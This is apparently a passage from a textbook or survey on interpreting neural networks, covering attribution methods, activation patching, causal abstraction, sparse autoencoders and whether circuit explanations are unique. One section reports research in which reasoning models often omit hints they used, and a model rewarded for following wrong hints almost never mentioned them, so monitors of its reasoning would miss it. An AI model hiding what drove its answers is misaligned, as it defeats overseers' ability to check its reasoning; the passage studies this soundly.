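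A defender can reply that Shapley values measure something else. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes what a feature adds when all the others are available from what it adds on average over all subsets of them. Applying online adds nothing in the first sense but something in the second, so its value of 0.17 is correct as a measure of the second. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the critics respond that the values also fail to match what we learn from adversarial examples, which are small input changes that alter the output.

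The reply successfully defends the mathematics, but not the way people usually read the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an influential early paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. An applicant would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the prediction about them.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics narrow their objection to the value function and keep the Shapley average. If we let $v(S)$ be 1 when the features in $S$ are a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, each document in the example gets a score of 1/3 and applying online gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews the work on rigorous replacements for SHAP. Such scores are likely to be slow to compute for networks, because even checking one sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

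### Controlled tests of attribution

Any of these methods should produce scores that depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer. Maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, stayed much the same even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Failing this check is strong evidence against Guided Backpropagation. Passing it is much weaker evidence for a method, because a score can respond to the weights and still be the same whether the network's output rises or falls with an input.

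Bilodeau and colleagues set a harder test, in which they could find the correct answers by querying the networks. They used five standard tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. For each, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. One task was to tell from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

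SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there, but failed on others. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The image result is less damaging because each "feature" was a single pixel, and people normally use attribution maps to find regions. The results on tables are more worrying for lenders because a rejected applicant might want to raise or lower a single feature.

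Approximation can add further errors. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on classifiers small or simple enough for exact computation. The two methods almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### A language model's stated reasons

A large language model can also explain itself in words. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this text as a report of how the model reached the answer. The text is another explanation from outside, because the reader doesn't see the computation. But the model also processes the text while producing the answer, so the text can be part of what causes the answer.

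Researchers can test such reasoning by introducing a possible cause of the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer, or data attached to the question that contained the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned using it. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

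Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where it was rewarded for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone checking the reasoning for this behaviour would have missed nearly all of it.

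A model could use these hints by simply copying the answer, without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that the results therefore make monitoring look less effective than it is. It tested hints that a model could use only after substantial reasoning, and found that the model's written reasoning almost always revealed their use. So written reasoning is better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple influence such as a professor's opinion.

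These figures all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. The test is easy to repeat. If a language model refuses q and gives q's debt as the reason, the lender can lower the debt in the application and run the model again. If the model still refuses q, that reduction in debt was not enough to change the decision, though the debt may still have been one of several reasons that were each enough for a refusal.

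## Experiments that intervene inside networks

Changing an application and rerunning the model tests an explanation using only the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone with access to a network's weights can also change a number partway through the computation. A bank can run q's application through a network twice, alter one internal value the second time, and know that nothing else differed, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient both with and without a drug. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", so the hidden confounders that can bias studies of patients and borrowers do not arise, although working out what a changed output means is harder than making the change.

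### Ablation, patching and mediation

A tiny network can compute the linear loan score from earlier with two hidden neurons. The first holds twice the applicant's income, the second holds the debt, and the output is the first minus the second minus 4, all divided by 3. The network approves applicant A with a score of 1 and refuses q with a score of −1/3.

Ablation replaces a component's value with an uninformative one. Setting q's debt neuron to zero raises the score to 2/3, so the network approves q. But zero represents an applicant with no debt, and there are no such applicants among the past cases. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, cautions that zeroing a component takes a network outside its normal range. A common alternative is to use the component's average value. For q's income neuron this changes nothing, because q's income is average, and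 the result could wrongly suggest that income doesn't matter. Attribution scores had the same problem when the baseline was the average.

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with the corresponding value from a run on another input. To find out why the network approves A but not q, we can copy A's values into q's run one at a time.

| Run | Income neuron | Debt neuron | Score | Decision |
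|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | approved |
| q | 6 | 3 | −1/3 | refused |
| q with A's income neuron | 8 | 3 | 1/3 | approved |
| q with A's debt neuron | 6 | 1 | 1/3 | approved |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction denoising, and it shows which values are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Here, either of A's values is enough to get q approved. Noising copies values the other way, from q into A, and shows which values are necessary. A stays approved with either one of q's values, so neither of A's values is necessary for its approval. The results are reversed for q's refusal, where both of q's values are necessary and neither alone is sufficient to get A refused. A researcher who ran only one kind of patching could therefore report that both neurons are crucial or that neither is, depending on which kind they ran.

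To compare patches across inputs, researchers often rescale the result. With $g$ for the output score, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the recovery as

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The clean run is the one that shows the behaviour, which here is A's. Each patch in the table recovers half the difference between q and A.

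Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component. To measure the indirect effect, we leave the input unchanged and set the component to the value it would have had with the changed input. To measure the direct effect, we change the input and hold the component at its old value. In the loan network the two effects add up to the total. They don't in the earlier network, where a backup component supplies any part of the score $s$ that the main component doesn't. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, so the total effect is 1. The indirect effect is also 1, because setting only the main component to 1 raises the output by 1. The direct effect is 1 too, because the backup supplies the whole score when we raise $s$ and hold the main component at 0.

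Ablating the main component would have shown no effect, while mediation analysis attributes the whole output to it. Both results are correct, so it is worth running several tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on held-out examples.

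Testing every connection separately takes one intervention each, so the computation required grows with the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, try to avoid interventions. They record the components' values on many inputs and use sparse linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic cases and one real task, this recovered circuits about as accurately as leading intervention-based methods, with a fraction of the computation. The result raises doubts about whether the more elaborate methods are needed, but regression finds associations, even inside a network. Yin and colleagues therefore aim to find which components depend on which, and do not claim to measure the causal effect of each connection.

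### Checking a network against an algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. To learn what it represents, researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can pair each of its variables with a group of neurons so that setting a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always give matching results.

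Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ and stores the result at some location $L$, then adds $z$. To test it, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the value at $L$. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite $L$ with the recorded value. This replacement is an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$ instead of 6.

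The table shows three possible networks. All of them add correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from their ordinary outputs.

| What L holds | Value for 1, 2, 3 | Value for 4, 5, 6 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y$, to which the network then adds $z$ | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| $x$, with $y + z$ computed elsewhere | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| $x + y$, but no later part reads it | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Only the first gives 12. In the third network, a probe could read $x + y$ from $L$ perfectly, even though $L$ does not affect the output. Geiger and colleagues object to probes for this reason.

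A single swap can succeed by luck. The second network passes whenever the two inputs have the same $y$, which happens for 10% of random pairs of inputs. The third passes whenever the two inputs have the same $x + y$, which happens for 6.7%. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's:

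$$\mathrm{IIA} = P\big(N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)\big).$$

$N$ is the network, $C$ is the algorithm, and $S$ is the variable matched to $L$. The network and the algorithm both run on input $a$, with the swapped value taken from input $a'$. In the addition task, an accuracy of 10% would clearly be a failure. A network that only approves or refuses could score much higher by chance, because many swaps should leave the decision unchanged.

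*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and extends the swap to variables spread over many neurons. The researcher changes the coordinates, for instance by rotating them, swaps one of the new coordinates, and then returns to the original coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues also tested trained networks on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known logical procedure generates the right answers step by step. A network based on BERT, a pretrained language model, got 88% of test cases right, while an older recurrent design got 46%. For each step of the procedure, the researchers took 1,000 examples and tried swaps between all million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the output the procedure predicted and at least one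 swap should change the answer. For almost every step, they found a sizeable set for the BERT network and much smaller ones for the recurrent network. Probes found information about one of these steps at nearly every location they tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

The match was still partial, and the explanation covers only the examples in each set. One response is to combine hypotheses. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It considers five possible states for a layer: all three numbers separate, any one of the three pairs summed, or all three summed. It then compares the interchange intervention accuracy of these states at each layer.

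### From activations to attribution graphs

For addition, we could write down the candidate algorithms in advance. Nobody can do that for most of what a large language model does, and its neurons often respond to several unrelated features, possibly because of superposition. Researchers therefore try to find readable features first. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rebuilds the values $h$ in one layer from a long list of features, few of which are active at once:

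$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = d_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Feature $i$ has a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to both text mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

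An autoencoder describes the values at one point in a network but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder has a similar form but learns to predict a block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace every block of ordinary neurons in a language model with transcoders whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They keep the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

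On its own, the replacement is a mediocre copy. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever the features fail to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the original's values. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the error nodes make up the difference.

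With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to target feature $t$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the contributions add up to the target's value before its threshold. Suppose two features contribute 0.8 and −0.3 and an error node contributes 0.2. The target's value is 0.7, and 0.2 of that comes from something nobody can read.

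An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt. The tracing largely follows *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which starts at the end of a path and works backwards. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and people then group similar features by hand.

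### Two findings from a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. They treated each graph as a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model. They tested each hypothesis by changing the features' values in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

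In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. The graph contained both a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "say Austin", and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave words that weren't capitals.

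They then ran an experiment much like the addition test. They replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features recorded from the same question asked about Oakland. A model that looks up the capital of whatever state it has identified should then answer "Sacramento", and this model did. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

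The other finding concerns a rhyming poem, in which the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. This is good evidence of planning in this poem. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

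Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their results show that a mechanism can occur, but not how often. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that also process images.

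### What sparse features get wrong

Reconstruction error is the easiest failure to measure. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the layer's values unexplained. Adding features brings diminishing returns. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder never activated, compared with 65% in the largest. The largest had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many that activated in the sample.

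The features that do activate may not be the ones the network uses. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented three features with directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, each of length 1. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the neurons hold $w_1 + w_2$, which also has length 1. An autoencoder can describe this with two features, at a penalty of 2, or with one extra feature meaning "1 and 2 together", at a penalty of 1. Both descriptions are exact, so if the pair is common, training favours the merged feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists other known problems, including duplicated features, concepts that split into several narrower features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start.

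Attribution graphs have these problems and some of their own. They show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why it moved. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an acronym for a name that begins with "National", yet that word has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that its main role was to direct attention. The intervention tests can also be less independent than they look, because the technique holds the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

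It isn't clear that these methods are always worth the added complexity. Ameisen and colleagues find that cross-layer transcoders give simpler circuits, but say that single-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can also produce useful insights. Templeton and colleagues concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether features capture the model's computation. A reasonable reply is that error nodes at least make the missing part visible, and that a successful swap in the original model is evidence however the researchers found the features. This reply supports the Texas and California result, but does little for the three quarters of prompts where the graph was not satisfying.

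### Networks trained to have few weights

Another response is to train a network that needs no replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

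They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other component was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks with a similar training loss. Each circuit was sufficient for its task by construction, and it was also necessary, because removing it from the full network severely damaged performance on the task.

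The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other, and an attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A second circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the researchers could predict mistakes. One open bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, but so do two among 20, so a long nested list should look like a shorter flat one. The full network made this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors. Long lists caused the same mistake in similarly capable dense networks, which is probably the most impressive result because it suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

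Later work looks at single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would have been hard to find without knowing the task. Some components of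 the sparse models still serve several purposes.

To learn about existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became far more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, but with this approach researchers would not need to run the sparse model in place of the dense one.

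### How far the results reach

Every patching score or interchange accuracy is an average over particular inputs and interventions. Asiaee recommends stating both, because changing either changes the claim. Swapping each variable of a proposed algorithm with a probability of 0.1 is a mild test, while swapping each with a probability of 0.5 is much more severe, and an explanation may pass one but not the other. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random tests are enough to estimate an average score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but a margin of one point takes about 18,400. These figures hold only if researchers fix the number of tests beforehand rather than stopping when the result looks good. In his own experiments, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. Even a high score on many tests doesn't rule out a different explanation that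 would pass the same tests.

Within those bounds, the experiments identify real causes of a model's output, but only causes inside the model. Suppose a hospital trained a network on the pneumonia records described earlier. Researchers might find an internal value that represents asthma, swap it between patients, and see the predicted risk fall whenever it changed from "no asthma" to "asthma". This would show that the network predicts lower risk because of asthma, which the hospital would need to know before using it. But the swaps would give the same results whether patients were protected by asthma itself or by the extra care they received.

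## Whether internal explanations of a network are unique

Two explanations can pass the same tests and still disagree about how a network works. We can see this with exclusive-or, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. A bank might use it to flag a joint loan application that only one of the two applicants has signed. Both of these networks compute it:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$
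$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| Inputs | Neurons of f | Output of f | Neurons of g | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

In $f$, one neuron detects that only the first applicant has signed, and the other detects that only the second has. In $g$, the first neuron counts the signatures, and the second cancels the count if there are two. Both networks give the same outputs for the four possible applications, so we can't tell from those outputs which network the bank is using. The networks would differ on an input that no application produces, such as 0.5 and 0.5, where $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives 1.

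An intervention also distinguishes $f$ from $g$. If we run each network on the inputs 1 and 0, but replace its second neuron's value with the one it takes on the inputs 0 and 1, $f$ outputs 2 and $g$ outputs 1. Looking inside can therefore distinguish two networks that behave identically, but it may still leave several explanations of one network. The two neurons of $f$ are never active together on real applications, so we could read its last step as "at least one neuron is active" or as "exactly one neuron is active". The intervention makes both active, and the output of 2 favours the first reading.

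### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicting explanations of a network small enough for a program to try every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute exclusive-or. They tested two common research strategies. One finds a circuit that performs the task on its own, then interprets each of its neurons as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The other starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables perfectly under the swaps described in the previous section.

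| Question | Answer for exclusive-or |
|---|---|
| Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour? | No, 85 circuits do so without error |
| Does each circuit have only one interpretation? | No, the average is about 536 |
| Does only one algorithm match the network? | No, both of the algorithms tested match perfectly |
| Does a matching algorithm have only one location? | No, the two algorithms have 159 perfect matches in total |

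These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A working circuit with one harmless extra connection can count as a second circuit, and some interpretations differ only in cases that never arise, like the two readings of $f$. Méloux and colleagues also list the matches for another exclusive-or network, where four of 56 candidate formulas fit. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same rule in different words, and they occupy the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. Other matches, however, place "at least one" in different neurons, and rewording can't remove that difference, so the explanations are still not unique.

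The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks and also do far more, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect would be stronger.

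Méloux and colleagues tried to address scale by testing a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits. But they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, so the search was no larger than before.

### Alternative circuits in language models

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but a search can still find two that work. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two in GPT-2 for the task of reading about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and naming the recipient. After finding the first circuit, they searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each produces the correct name every time with all other connections switched off.

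This is good evidence that more than one circuit can perform the same task by itself. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses two separate mechanisms, because the search selects connections by how well they perform the task without the rest of the model. Removing the first subnetwork lowered accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second subnetwork's connections remained. Either the second subnetwork depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes when the first is missing.

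Chen and colleagues also found a working subnetwork with only three connections, but the search could find another good subnetwork when any one of the three was excluded. They conclude that a circuit found in this way is one valid realisation among many and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In an example from Goodfire, a model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 particular neurons makes it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random ones does not. Yavuz (2026) examines how many neurons such a group needs in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a single-author preprint. The study uses groups of 12, which have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so a program can test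 them all.

The main experiment tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character?". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. A few neurons were usually enough; the smallest effective subsets contained one to eight.

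In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions whose answer the full group changed | Of these, questions with separate effective subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets need not mean separate mechanisms. Suppose the model's score for "Scar" is 4 points above its score for "Simba", and each of the 12 neurons reduces this lead by 1 point. Any five neurons are then enough to change the answer, so the 12 contain two separate subsets that can each change it. If the lead is 8 points, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

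The results fit this account fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with smaller leads but only 4 of the 13 with larger ones. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff between small and large leads was chosen after seeing one model's results.

A group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing any information about the question. In another experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose between two possible capitals for each of ten countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same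 for every question.

The constant −4/3 in the linear loan score behaves the same way. Setting it to zero raises q's score from −1/3 to 1 and gets q approved, but replacing it with the constant from A's run changes nothing, since both runs use the same number. The constant affects the decision but contains no information about q. Yavuz therefore recommends replacing values with those from other questions, as well as comparing with random neurons.

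The experiments were small, with only 10 or 11 two-step questions per model, many of them shared across models. Each question had only one random group for comparison, and the interventions covered only the last token of the prompt. The subsets also come from 12 neurons that Yavuz had already selected, so even the smallest effective one isn't the model's complete circuit.

### Mapping any algorithm to any network

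The strategy that starts with an algorithm has a more general problem. When an algorithm's variables are spread over many neurons, researchers convert a layer's values into new coordinates before the swap. Rotations are the usual choice, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, a network matches every algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

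- The possible inputs form a finite or countable list, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

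The loan network from the previous section, whose hidden neurons hold twice the income and the debt, illustrates the proof. It approves A and B and refuses C, D and q. We can contrive an algorithm that first records in a note whether the debt is 1, then approves anyone with an income above 3.5 unless the note does not match their file. The note is normally correct, so the algorithm makes the same five decisions as the network. If we copy D's note into B's run, the note is wrong and the algorithm refuses B.

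The network never checks such a note, but we can still make it pass the test. We convert the network's two hidden values into two new coordinates, the note and a code number that identifies the applicant. The swap combines B's code number with D's note. No real applicant has this combination, so we may convert it back into any unused pair of hidden values. We choose 0 and 3, which give a score of −7/3 and therefore a refusal for B, matching the algorithm's prediction. We can do the same for every other swap. All the checking happens in the conversion, since the network only computes a score from the resulting hidden values.

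Sutter and colleagues also show that a computer can learn such conversions in practice. They used the task of naming the recipient and an algorithm that records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible conversion, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also partly matched the algorithm. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

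One response is to allow only rotations. A rotation can't use an applicant's identity to select a convenient replacement, so the network itself must do more of the computation. In the experiments, matches found with rotations improved roughly as the model learned the task. Another safeguard is to test the conversion on new data. The flexible conversion failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data. But rotations can miss information that a network represents along a curve, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

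Even rotations can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject. Nothing in the model uses this neuron's value. Suppose it holds −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another neuron, which controls the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A rotation can make one of its coordinates proportional to the sum of the two neurons.

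For "man" the sum is −3, and for "woman" it is 1. Copying the sum from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises it by 4, and converting back adds 2 to each neuron. The verb neuron goes from −1 to 1, so "the man is" becomes "the man are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model does not use gender. The paper reports similar false matches in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear conversions slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the conversion therefore prevents the easiest false matches, but a high score still needs other evidence to support it.

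### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that the lack of a unique explanation doesn't matter. If several explanations each predict what a network will do and allow people to control it, an engineer may not need to choose between them. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Explanations can also be non-unique in other model families. The linear support vector machine had two sets of case weights for the same boundary, and a lender could use either set to calculate the same decisions.

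The comparison with physics works only if the explanations agree wherever people will use them. The two formulations of mechanics always agree, but $f$ and $g$ agree on the four tested inputs and disagree at $(0.5, 0.5)$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this as one reason explanations generalise poorly, since those that fit the same data can diverge on new data. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for a narrow purpose, such as steering a model on familiar inputs. It is riskier for predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which is often why people look inside it.

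When a network has more than one possible internal explanation, a company can also choose a convenient one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this problem for explanations filed with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence is not robust to those choices. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking a company to fix its method in advance or to report results under several methods.

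Another response is to add criteria until only one explanation is left. Explanations often tie on simplicity, the most obvious criterion. "Only the first or only the second" and "at least one but not both" both describe exclusive-or with three logical steps, and $f$ and $g$ both have two hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

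They also point to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* by Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), which argues that an explanation should locate the components behind a behaviour and also describe what the system computes, by what steps, and how its components carry out those steps. Findings about one of these can then rule out proposals about another. In the small examples here, further tests removed wrong answers. The swap in $f$ favoured one reading of its last step, and values from other questions showed that the group of neurons that had seemed specific to each capital was not. But no one has shown that such criteria would leave exactly one explanation of a large network.

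Researchers can also ask the easier question of whether two explanations or two networks are equivalent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests checking whether different methods find equivalent features, which it considers easier than checking whether any of them finds the true ones. Agreement between methods would be reassuring, but methods that rely on the same assumption could all make the same mistake.

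*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares two networks without stating an explanation of either. The method alters parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should have the same explanation as the original. If the two networks work in the same way, measuring the similarity between internal values shouldn't show which network a variant came from. The score is near 1 when this measure can't identify the source network and near 0 when it always can.

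The researchers tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that count. Because the researchers knew how every network worked, this is strong evidence for the method on a small task.

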